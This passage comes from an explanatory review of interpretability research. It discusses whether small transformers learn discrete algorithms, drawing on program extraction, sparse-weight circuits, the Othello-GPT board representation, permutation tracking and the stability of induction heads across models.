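| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

(A formal language is a set of strings that follow a rule, such as correctly nested brackets. The network had to say which symbols could come next.)

The three failures on algorithmic tasks were in binary addition, copying strings with repeated symbols, and parity (deciding whether a string has an even number of 1s). These failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because some of the networks had not fully learned their task. The addition network got only 50% of sums right even at the lengths it had trained on.

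Networks that had learned short inputs perfectly but failed on long ones are more telling. Huang and colleagues had several, for tasks such as counting and copying where other networks succeeded, and could not decompile any of them. The only reason may have been that the networks behaved too erratically on long inputs for any program to match, so the researchers took six networks that were near-perfect on short inputs and looked for programs that matched them on those inputs alone. They found programs for three. For the other three, the match was still close to zero after they simplified the rescaling step, although these networks almost always gave the right answer on short inputs.

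Huang and colleagues could not decompile five of the formal-language networks, even though these scored 100% on the longest inputs. One of the five had learned brackets nested up to three deep, although the networks for depths of two, four and twelve could all be decompiled. For all five, replacing the rescaling with a constant changed the network's behaviour too much. These networks may use algorithms that this dialect cannot express concisely, or no short algorithm at all.

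Whether a program can be extracted depends on the training run as well as the task. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks for each of the eight algorithmic tasks, changing only the random seed. For finding the most frequent character, all ten networks handled long inputs and gave the same program. For counting from one number to another, only one network handled long inputs, and no other could be decompiled. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) gives a reason to expect such failures. A large transformer with random weights mixes many computations chaotically, so training may not easily find a short program even if one exists. Some runs were exceptions to the conjecture. Two networks for one task could be decompiled even though they didn't handle long inputs, and for another task all ten handled long inputs but only seven could be decompiled.

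On balance, this is good evidence that small transformers often learn short programs, and that handling longer inputs is a useful sign that one has done so. We can infer little from it about large language models, because the networks had at most four layers and 256 dimensions, and each had learned a single task. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to be expressible as a simple RASP program, because its training data are so varied, but that it might contain short programs for particular tasks.

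### Training networks to be readable

Another approach is to train models that are less tangled to begin with. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron in such a model has few connections, which makes it hard to spread one concept over many neurons.

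They tested the models on 20 tasks that each required a simple choice, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that performed well when they fixed every other part of the model at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well. Performance fell severely when they removed the circuit and kept everything else.

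The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. In the first MLP block, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. The circuit is very close to a discrete algorithm, with one variable for the mark's location and one for its type.

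Another circuit decides whether a list of lists needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a second head applies a threshold to the result. Gao and colleagues predicted that this would fail on long lists, because the same number of brackets gives a smaller average when there are more tokens. The full model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. Predicting a new kind of error is stronger evidence for an explanation than reproducing known answers. The model therefore relies on a heuristic that works for lists of ordinary length. The bracket program that Huang and colleagues extracted avoids the error by comparing its averages with the share of the start token, which shrinks at the same rate.

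The researchers chose these circuits because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day. More complex tasks still involved neurons with several roles.

These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match the most capable models. Making a model sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Adding parameters by widening the model, while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed, improved both. They could not go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the circuits readable.

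They propose two ways around this. One is to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 and look for the same circuits in larger dense models. This would work only if universality holds between sparse and dense models. The other is to train a sparse model together with a dense one and learn maps between their hidden states. In a first test, they changed the sparse model's variable for the type of quotation mark and mapped this change to a small dense model, which became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar test with colons had a weaker effect.

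### Small circuits that mislead

A small circuit that performs well is not necessarily the one the model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one, and the circuits looked interpretable. Drori then searched for a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" if it began with a man's name and "when" if it began with a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 parts for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she".

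Drori also tested the search on a task where the model's rule could be checked. The model had to complete sentences with two names, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", with a pronoun for the first person. In the examples used for the search, one name was always male and the other female, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. On such sentences the full model was right 81% of the time, so it must mostly have used the first name. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs found a circuit that performed well enough on the original examples. Many of these circuits were almost always wrong on the same-gender sentences because they relied on the second name, which the model mostly did not.

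This is partly because the search can remove any combination of parts, including ones whose effects happen to cancel out. Layer normalisation can also make a circuit look better than it is. If only a few of the parts that favour the right answer remain, the rescaling amplifies their small contribution. When Drori fixed the rescaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger.

These results do not carry over directly to Gao and colleagues' circuits, because Drori set the removed parts to zero instead of their average. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. With averages, even choosing "he" or "she" took about 100 parts. Drori criticizes the search, not sparse training, and *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports this distinction. It examines single weights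 instead of circuits and finds explanations for a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones, far more than in dense models.

### Is the program the only one that fits?

Drori could rule out the wrong rule because the two rules made different predictions on new sentences. But often several explanations pass every available test. Méloux and colleagues (2025) enumerated circuits and interpretations in tiny networks and found many that fit. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) describe the relationship between circuits and algorithms as many-to-many, meaning that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits.

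A network with two neurons is enough to see how this can happen. Let the inputs a and b be 0 or 1, and let

h₁ = ReLU(a + b), h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), output = h₁ − 2h₂

where an output above 0.5 counts as true. The network says whether exactly one input is 1. On one account, h₁ records whether at least one input is 1, h₂ records whether both are, and the answer is true if the first holds and the second doesn't. On another, h₁ counts the 1s, and the answer is true if the count is more than twice h₂. Both accounts pass every possible swap test. The disagreement here is mild, since knowing the count also tells you whether it is zero. In larger networks, the surviving accounts need not be so closely related.

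In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm for the same task if there is no limit on the map between hidden states and the algorithm's variables. The rough argument is that if every input produces a different hidden state, a complicated enough map can recover the input and compute the variables from it. If the later layers can also produce every possible output, then after any swap there is a hidden state that leads to the answer the algorithm requires, and the map can be built to select it. The map then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

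The problem also arises in practice. One experiment tested language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, on completing a sentence with the right person's name. With a flexible map, the models matched an algorithm for this task on 100% of swaps.

The proof no longer applies if researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they do not always do so. Linear maps can also give misleading results, as happened with the spurious carry variable in Llama-3.1 8B.

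One could instead prefer the simplest explanation that fits. The map needed for a perfect match became simpler as the language models were trained, so simplicity does seem to track something that a network learns. However, nobody has a principled way to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map, and in Drori's experiments a search for the smallest circuit often found the wrong one.

Huang and colleagues repeated their extraction many times on each of 21 networks, varying how strongly the method favoured short programs. For ten networks, every successful run gave the same program. For 17, every run kept either a subset or a superset of the connections in the published program. This agreement makes it unlikely that the programs are accidents of a particular run, but it does not rule out a bias in the method, which would affect every run.

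It may also be possible to tell whether two networks use the same algorithm without deciding how to describe it. Sun and Toneva make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. If the two networks share an algorithm, a network's hidden states should be no more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. They tested this on six hand-written RASP programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sorted the list and two looked for duplicates. Similarity was high between versions of the same program. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.43 within the sorting group but 0.01 between the sorting programs and those that looked for duplicates.

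They then applied the score to two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. The score was much higher for two models from the same family than for two from different families, which agrees with earlier findings that the families use different circuits. If this holds up, researchers could explain a small model and use the score to check whether the explanation applies to a larger one. But two sets of hidden states score as similar when a linear map can turn one into the other, so this method too depends on information being stored linearly.

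## Tracking a changing state: permutations and the game of Othello

For some tasks, the discrete variables seem obvious in advance. A program can follow three cups being swapped by storing their order and updating it after each swap, and it can follow a board game by storing the board and updating it after each move. If language models learn discrete algorithms, these tasks are good places to look for them. But on a long input, a transformer can't run either program by making one update after another.

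### Combining moves in pairs

A transformer's depth limits how many swaps it can track, because the attention heads in each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. If the order of the cups after the first swap is ready after layer 1, the order after the second can't be ready before layer 2. Tracking 100 swaps would then need 100 layers, and a transformer with 12 layers would get only as far as the twelfth swap. A recurrent network avoids this limit by applying the same update at every step.

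Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, describe a way round this. Two moves in a row amount to one combined move, and a network can work out the combined move without knowing how the objects were arranged beforehand. Take three objects in the order ABC, and four swaps:

| Swap | Places exchanged | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | first and second | BAC |
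| 2 | second and third | BCA |
| 3 | first and third | ACB |
| 4 | first and second | CAB |

Swaps 1 and 2 together send the first object to the end and move the other two forward. Swaps 3 and 4 happen to have the same effect. One layer can work out both combined moves at once, and a second layer can merge them into a single move that turns ABC into CAB, without using the order after swap 3.

In general, let M(t, l) be the combined move that the hidden state of token t holds after layer l. Then

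M(t, l) = M(t − 2^(l−1), l − 1) followed by M(t, l − 1)

Each layer doubles the number of moves covered, so three layers are enough for 8 swaps and seven for 100. Liu and colleagues proved that the same method works for any finite automaton (another name for a finite state machine). They call such a solution a shortcut because it needs far fewer layers than there are moves, but its answers are exact. Their construction does need a wider network, with more dimensions, as the number of states grows.

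With five or more objects, doing much better is probably impossible. Liu and colleagues show that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable width could track five objects over any number of moves only if two classes of circuits that theorists believe to be different are the same.

They also trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 moves. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences, even with five objects. The networks were less reliable on unusual inputs. When the task was to say whether a sequence contained an even number of 1s, accuracy fell for counts that had been rare in training and for longer sequences, perhaps because the network counted the 1s and had memorised which counts are even. Liu and colleagues fixed the problem by training a transformer to write out each intermediate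 state as text and biasing its attention towards recent tokens. It then learned the step-by-step solution, because every token it writes allows another pass through the layers.

### Parity as a first step

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, tested whether trained models combine moves in pairs. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models of various sizes on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects, starting from either weights pretrained on text or random weights.

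Their main test was a form of activation patching. They changed the first move of a sequence, ran the model on the changed version, and restored the original hidden states of the first few tokens in one layer. If a model combines moves in pairs, information about the first move travels towards the end of the sequence in jumps that double in length with each layer. The number of tokens they have to restore to recover the original answer should therefore also double with each layer.

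Some models roughly matched this pattern. Others showed a mixture of it and another pattern, which Li and colleagues traced to parity. Every swap turns an even arrangement into an odd one or the reverse, so counting swaps rules out half of the possibilities. In the example above, four swaps leave only ABC, BCA and CAB. The models with the mixed pattern computed the parity in their first few layers, then combined moves in pairs to choose among the remaining arrangements.

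Several other measurements support this account. In a three-object model that used parity, two attention heads favoured odd permutations at 90% and 86% of the sequence lengths tested, whereas no head in a model without the parity step did so at more than about 3%. After roughly the second layer, a probe gave the correct arrangement a probability of one third, as expected if the hidden state contains the parity and nothing else useful. Near the last layer, the six arrangements formed a triangular prism, with the even ones on one face and the odd ones on the opposite face. The pairs of even and odd arrangements joined by an edge varied between training runs. With five objects the geometry was less regular, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models partly relied on heuristics or memorisation to determine what parity could not.

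No model went through the moves one at a time. For three objects, a model can instead track the parity along with a count of rotations modulo 3, which takes only a fixed number of layers, but no model did this.

Model size had little influence on which of the two mechanisms a model learned. Architecture and starting weights mattered more. GPT-2 models split about evenly, while Pythia models tended not to use parity if they had already learned to predict text and tended to use it if they were trained from scratch. Sometimes two runs that differed only in the order of the training examples learned different mechanisms. Li and colleagues could also steer the outcome by training models on another task first. Models first trained to predict parity went on to use it, while models first trained to continue sequences in which certain permutations tended to occur together never did.

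Both kinds of model were almost perfect up to about the length they had trained on and much worse beyond it, but those without the parity step generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. The models with the parity step still got the parity right at lengths where they got the full arrangement wrong. In five runs where the sequences grew longer during training, every model mastered 25 moves, but only the two without the parity step could then handle 50.

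This is good evidence for a discrete algorithm that works over a limited range of lengths. Parity is an unusual shortcut because, unlike most heuristics, it is always correct, although it gives only part of the answer. Li and colleagues stress that their patterns are necessary but not sufficient for each mechanism. They also trained the models on this one task, so it is unclear whether a language model does anything similar when it reads a story in which characters pass objects to each other.

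### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello is a harder case. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A single move can flip discs in several directions, and a disc may change colour many times.

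In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers and 512-dimensional hidden states, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was just a list of squares, such as C5 or D6, with no rules or board. The model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation alone can't explain this, because the top prediction of a second model, trained without the roughly one quarter of possible games that open on C5, was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

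They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the hidden states. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, while small neural networks with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. To check that the model used this information, they adjusted its hidden states until the probe's output for one disc changed colour. The model's predictions then mostly matched the altered board, with an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

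A non-linear probe, however, might be computing the board rather than reading it from the model, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely removed this doubt with a linear probe. The probe predicted whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than whether it was black or white. It got 99.6% of squares right in the best layer, against 75% for black and white.

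The reason is that a disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. No linear function of "mine" and "black to move" can express this. It also makes sense for the model to store discs as "mine" or "yours", since the same rules then apply on every turn. Researchers had missed this simple encoding because they were looking for whether each disc was black or white, as a human spectator would describe it.

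Editing the board with these directions takes only vector addition. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for one square to the hidden state in each layer, and the model's predictions then matched the edited board about as well as they had with the earlier method. They could also erase a disc, and they found a direction for whether the latest move had flipped a given disc.

A probe might still do well by recording who played on each square and ignoring the flips. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested this by calculating how much of the board one could predict by assuming that discs never change colour. The linear probe closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, so the hidden states do reflect the flips. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites earlier work that found a linear encoding of the board even in a transformer with one layer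 and one head, and a clearer one in deeper networks.

Later in the game, from about move 30, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common as the game went on. Few squares are empty by then and many of them are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough to find them. Editing the model's representation of the board still changed its predictions at this stage, so Nanda and colleagues suggested that the model has several circuits for finding legal moves.

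### Many narrow rules

Finding the board state inside the model doesn't explain how the model computes it. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) looked for the procedure and found many local rules, which they described in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report on the forum LessWrong.

Working out which squares are empty is the simplest part. A square that has been played on never becomes empty again, so attention heads in the first layer only have to pass on which squares have appeared in the list of moves. Working out the colours of the discs is harder. One rule in the first two layers is roughly that if the latest move was on A4, and B4 and C4 are filled, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to the player who just moved. This is a sensible guess because such a move often captures that row, but the rule doesn't check whose discs are on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong. Later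 layers then correct the mistake, so the model takes longer to reach the right colours.

Other neurons detect when a move is legal. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that make some square playable, and Lin and colleagues found neurons in three of the later layers that together recognised about 75% of them almost perfectly. Each neuron responded only to patterns that made one particular square playable. Ablating one of these neurons usually made the model slightly less likely to choose that square and hardly affected other squares. Similar neurons in the last layer instead lowered the probability of choosing their square. Some neurons responded mainly to the move number, which is useful because corners are rarely playable early in a game.

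Lin and colleagues' best guess was that the model has only a collection of independent heuristics, though they couldn't rule out a compact algorithm alongside them. In the comments on their post, one reader objected that any algorithm would look like this on parallel hardware. A program that uses a few nested loops to check legal moves still performs a long series of local checks when it runs. If all the checks happen at once, only the checks remain. On this view, the important question is whether a short description generates the whole list of rules.

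The objection works well for legal moves, because one rule generates all the patterns. From the square being played, a line in one of the eight directions must contain one or more of the opponent's discs followed by one of the player's own. Applied to the whole board, this rule produces exactly 1,036 patterns. The neurons that detect them therefore come close to a discrete algorithm written out in full, although the model has to learn it separately for each square. The objection works less well for the colours of the discs. The rule about A4 can be wrong, so it is not a case of a correct general rule, and the model relies on other rules to correct for it.

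The architecture may leave little alternative. To compute which discs a move flips, the model needs the colours of the discs before the move, which depend on all the earlier flips. If a later layer computes the board after move 20, the earlier layers can't use that result to process move 21. Combining moves in pairs is also unrealistic, at least in the form Liu and colleagues proved possible. That method needs a network whose width grows with the number of states, and a board of 64 squares with three options each has up to 3^64 states, or about 3 × 10^30.

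### What a decodable board proves

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a philosophical standard for representation, under which an internal state represents something if it helps cause the relevant behaviour and the model uses it in a way that explains the model's success. Othello-GPT represents the board by this standard. *MetaOthello* (2026), which studies variants of the game, defines each variant by a starting board, a rule for which moves are legal and a rule for how a move changes the board. Showing that a model has learned an algorithm requires more than reading the board with a probe, because the probe finds only the result of the last rule.

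Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, proposed testing a model's knowledge of the rules through its behaviour alone. If two openings lead to the same position, a model that stores the board must allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different positions, some continuation must be legal after one and illegal after the other, and the model should distinguish the two cases.

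Checking whether the next move is legal is a much weaker test. In a hypothetical version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A model that picks a column at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it contains no information about the board.

Vafa and colleagues first applied their tests to transformers trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Nearly every turn the models suggested was legal, and a linear probe identified the current intersection at least 91% of the time. But when two routes led to the same intersection with the same destination, the models often allowed different continuations. A model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 on this test and one trained on random routes scored 0.50, where 1 is perfect. This inconsistency made the shortest-route model worse at handling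 detours. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%.

For Othello, the result depended on the training data. The model trained on random games did well on both tests and kept making legal moves after the researchers replaced some of its moves. The model that Li and colleagues had trained on championship games failed, usually treating two openings that led to the same board as different. Yet a non-linear probe could read about 90% of its squares correctly, so it is possible to decode most of the board from a model that doesn't consistently act on it. Vafa and colleagues conclude that random data reveal more of the underlying structure. This is plausible, but the random-game model was also trained on well over a hundred times as many games.

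In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied what a model relies on when it learns something new from a few examples. They assigned random labels to states, fine-tuned a model on a small sample, and examined its predictions for other inputs. If the model generalises according to the board, it should give the same label to move lists that lead to the same board, and often different labels to lists that lead to different boards. The Othello models instead tended to group boards that had the same legal next moves.

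In the same study, the researchers took a transformer that accurately predicted planetary orbits and fine-tuned it to predict forces. It produced a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed with the sample of solar systems. This is strong evidence against a single Newtonian mechanism that the model can reuse. The Othello result is harder to interpret. Fine-tuning builds most easily on information near the output, which in a model trained to predict legal moves is probably the set of legal moves. The board could still be an essential intermediate step, as the editing experiments suggest.

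Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, agree that decoding the board reveals little about how the model handles the rules, and they looked for the rules in the random-game model's hidden states. Linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones. They could also distinguish moves onto an occupied square, moves that trap nothing, and moves legal only for the other player. Cao and colleagues then tried to detect illegal moves without labelled examples, by measuring how far the hidden state shifts from one token to the next. Given one legal and one illegal move, this method ranked the illegal one as more suspicious about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some trace of legality in the hidden states is to be expected, because the model was trained only to predict legal moves. Cao and colleagues have not yet tested whether changing the hidden states along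 the probes' directions would make the model break a particular rule.

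## Induction heads: whether a mechanism found in one model recurs in another

If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head makes B more likely. Elhage and colleagues discovered these heads in 2021, in two-layer transformers without MLP blocks. Induction heads form in models trained on ordinary text, whereas the networks that track permutations or Othello boards each learned one artificial task. Researchers have found them in models of many sizes, which makes them the best-known candidate for a universal circuit.

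### How two heads complete a pattern

The mechanism needs two attention heads in different layers. Take the text "Ada Byron met Tom. Ada", with each word as one token.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head gives nearly all its attention to the token just before the current one and copies that token's identity. The hidden state of "Byron" now holds two facts: this token is "Byron", and the one before it was "Ada".
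2. In a later layer, the induction head processes the second "Ada". It gives a high attention weight to any earlier token whose recorded predecessor matches the current token. Only "Byron" qualifies.
3. The induction head copies the identity of "Byron" into the hidden state of the second "Ada", which raises the logit for "Byron" as the next token.

Let t(i) be the token at position i. The head's attention from position i to position j is high when t(j − 1) = t(i), and the head then raises the logit of t(j). In the pattern A B … A → B, i is the position of the second A and j is the position of B. The rule doesn't depend on what A and B are, so it also works for names that never occurred in training. This is a discrete algorithm with one variable per token (its predecessor) and two look-ups. Huang and colleagues extracted the same procedure from their list-copying network.

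One layer is not enough, because an attention weight depends only on the hidden states of the two tokens involved, and before the first layer the hidden state of "Byron" contains nothing about "Ada".

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for induction heads in 34 transformers, the largest with about 13 billion parameters. MLP blocks made it too hard to read the mechanism from the weights, so they defined an induction head by how it responds to a repeated sequence of random tokens. It must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise that token's logit. Random tokens rule out ordinary word associations as an explanation. But a head could pass this test through a different mechanism, so finding such a head in a large model doesn't by itself show that the two-step mechanism is there.

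### How much they explain

A model's predictions usually improve as it reads more of a text. Researchers call this in-context learning, and Olsson and colleagues measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th token and the 500th. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about one and a half times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period. A one-layer model showed no such rise and formed no induction heads.

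The models' mistakes are also consistent with this explanation. During this window, one model became better at predicting the repeated name "The Dursleys" in the opening of a Harry Potter book, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Two things that develop together may share a cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. An attention weight comes from comparing a vector for the current token with a vector, called a key, for each earlier token. They let each head blend a token's key k(j) with the key of the token before it:

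blended key at j = s · k(j) + (1 − s) · k(j − 1)

where s is a learned number between 0 and 1. This supplies the information that a single layer lacks. One-layer models now developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also reports ablations of attention heads. In small models without MLP blocks, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models with MLP blocks, the heads clearly contributed, but the evidence that they were the main source was only suggestive. The paper reports no ablations for the full-scale models. The compute needed to ablate every head grows roughly as N^1.33 for a model with N parameters, so a model twice the size needs about two and a half times as much.

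In their 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues gave examples of heads that passed the random-token test and also did something more abstract. One helped translate between English, French and German by attending to the earlier word whose translation should come next. Another matched lines of text by their pattern. At the end of "January bird", it attended mainly to "April fish", which also pairs a month with an animal, and less to "grey bird". On similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to the right places. These heads seem to apply the induction rule to tokens that are similar rather than identical, which makes it plausible that induction explains much of in-context learning in large models. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that the evidence for this was mainly correlational.

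Later work has narrowed the claim. In-context learning can also mean picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt, such as countries paired with their capitals. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) attributes this ability mainly to function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task, so induction heads can no longer serve as the general explanation of learning from examples. Function-vector heads tend to be slightly deeper in the model than induction heads, and the two groups have few heads in common, although heads in one group often score fairly high on the measure for the other. This finding is compatible with the earlier one, because a model could use induction heads to predict a repeated name and other heads to work out a task.

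Ablating heads one at a time can also be misleading. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer attention-only network on sequences of two labelled images followed by a third image to label. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the network could only get the answer from the context. All eight heads in the second layer behaved like induction heads to some degree. Accuracy was still around 98% after removing the strongest head, and also after removing the other seven instead. Removing any one of those seven would have made that head look as if it did nothing.

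The connections between heads were also redundant. Three previous-token heads fed the induction heads, and each was enough on its own to give at least one of the strongest induction heads better-than-chance accuracy. This network had two groups of partly interchangeable heads where the textbook example has a single pair.

### What could be the same in two models

Suppose a researcher finds an induction head in one model, as head 5 of layer 6. The number 5 is useless for finding it in another model, because swapping two heads in a layer, along with their weights, changes nothing. The layer might be more informative. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which components of two models may correspond:

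- Function: they do the same job.
- Position: they are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- Development: they appear at a similar point in training.
- Relation: they connect to other components in the same way, as an induction head depends on a previous-token head.
- Configuration: they occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations.

Trott regards shared function as the minimum for calling two circuits the same. Shared behaviour of the whole model is a weaker criterion, since the Clock and Pizza networks add the same numbers by different algorithms. Even if two models each have a head with the same function, their algorithms may differ, because an algorithm also depends on how the heads combine.

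Induction heads occur in models of many sizes, at similar relative depths and at a similar stage of training. Trott adds that they share a relation to previous-token heads by definition, though Olsson and colleagues' test on random tokens does not establish that relation. Trott also suggests that induction heads recur because their rule involves only tokens and their order, and directly helps predict the next token. By this reasoning, mechanisms that humans define in abstract terms should be less consistent across models.

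### Training the same model again

A mechanism should transfer most easily between two training runs that differ only in their random seed. The Pythia project released several such runs for each of its smaller model sizes, along with snapshots taken during training.

These runs also differ somewhat in behaviour. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much the runs' predictions differed on the same text. Between steps 256 and 2,000, the predictions moved apart even though every run was improving. They began to converge again at about step 2,000, around the time induction heads form. Larger models, up to 410 million parameters, converged faster, while the smallest ended up about as far apart as they had started. The runs agreed most on frequent words and function words such as "the", and least on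 rare words, nouns and verbs.

The timing of simple mechanisms is more regular. Trott looked at previous-token heads in nine runs of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For a text of n tokens, a head's score was its average attention to the preceding token:

score = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ A(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n

In models of every size, high-scoring heads emerged around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. When the highest score was plotted over training, the curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. These figures slightly overstate the similarity, since any two curves that are flat and then rise at about the same point will correlate strongly. In larger models the heads emerged a little earlier and ended up with higher scores. The layer where they emerged was much less predictable than when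 they emerged. Trott measured only attention and did not test what the heads contributed to predictions.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found the same contrast for heads with a more specialised job, which developed at a similar time across runs but not always in the same layer. They studied how Pythia models use a neighbouring word to settle the meaning of an ambiguous one, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In Pythia-14M, they looked for the head that attended most strongly from "lamb" to the disambiguating word. This head was in layer 3 in about half of the nine runs and in layer 4 in the rest. In both groups, attention changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

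Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, studied this on a larger scale. They trained 26 variants of GPT-style models, with 7 to 124 million parameters, from scratch with new seeds. Each of the smaller variants had 50 runs and each of the largest had five. To compare heads without relying on their numbering, they matched each head h with the most similar head g in the same layer of another run:

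stability of h = average, over the other runs, of the highest similarity between h and any g

Similarity here is the cosine between two heads' attention weights, averaged over 100 prompts, and equals 1 if the weights are proportional.

In a model with eight layers, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers were generally the least stable, and the dip was larger in deeper models and for longer prompts. Matching heads across layers raised the scores only slightly, so most of the missing heads had not simply moved to another layer. The 0.70 figure may overstate the agreement, because the best match among several candidates will be somewhat similar by chance.

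The hidden states were more stable than the heads that contribute to them. One would expect this if later layers depend on certain information, regardless of which heads supply it. The comparison is loose, though, because Bali and colleagues measured similarity differently for hidden states. They also found signs that unstable heads matter more to predictions in later layers, but the correlations were small and noisy.

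Singh and colleagues suggest that a new seed may change which head does a job because the heads compete to reduce the loss, much as frequencies compete in modular addition, and different starting weights can favor a different head. They retrained their small network from the same starting weights several times, each time with only one head active in the second layer. Every head could learn the task alone, but some took longer, and the fastest was also the one that became strongest when all eight trained together. A head's starting weights don't fully determine how it ranks, because the heads evidently also affect one another's progress. The head that finished second in the full network was the third slowest when trained alone.

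Redundancy adds to the variation because, when several heads can share a task, training can divide it among them in many ways that give equally good predictions. Bali and colleagues reduced some of this variation by switching to AdamW, an optimiser that applies weight decay separately from its other updates. Heads became more stable in the deeper models and in all the models without MLP blocks, and the quality of predictions hardly changed. How far a circuit transfers therefore depends partly on how developers train their models.

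### From small models to large ones

Tigges and colleagues (2024) compared circuits across Pythia sizes, including one for completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". As Sun and Toneva report, the Pythia models used a consistent circuit for this task at every scale, but the larger ones needed more components for it. GPT-2 models used a different circuit. This is encouraging for transfer within a family, provided that one is looking for the algorithm and not for a list of heads. (Whether a circuit survives a change of wording within one model is a separate question.)

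Ablation is less informative in models with more components. Rivière and Trott found that removing key heads did about 30 times more damage in Pythia-14M than in Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads, 16 times as many. At the last layer of the larger model, removing six key heads did no more damage than removing six others from the same layers. But the larger model's heads had a clearer role. When the researchers changed "friendly lamb" to "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two key heads in Pythia-14M attended to "of", so it was mostly a previous-token head. The other still attended to "friendly", but neither worked well when a verb determined the meaning of "lamb". Some heads in Pythia-410M handled both changes.

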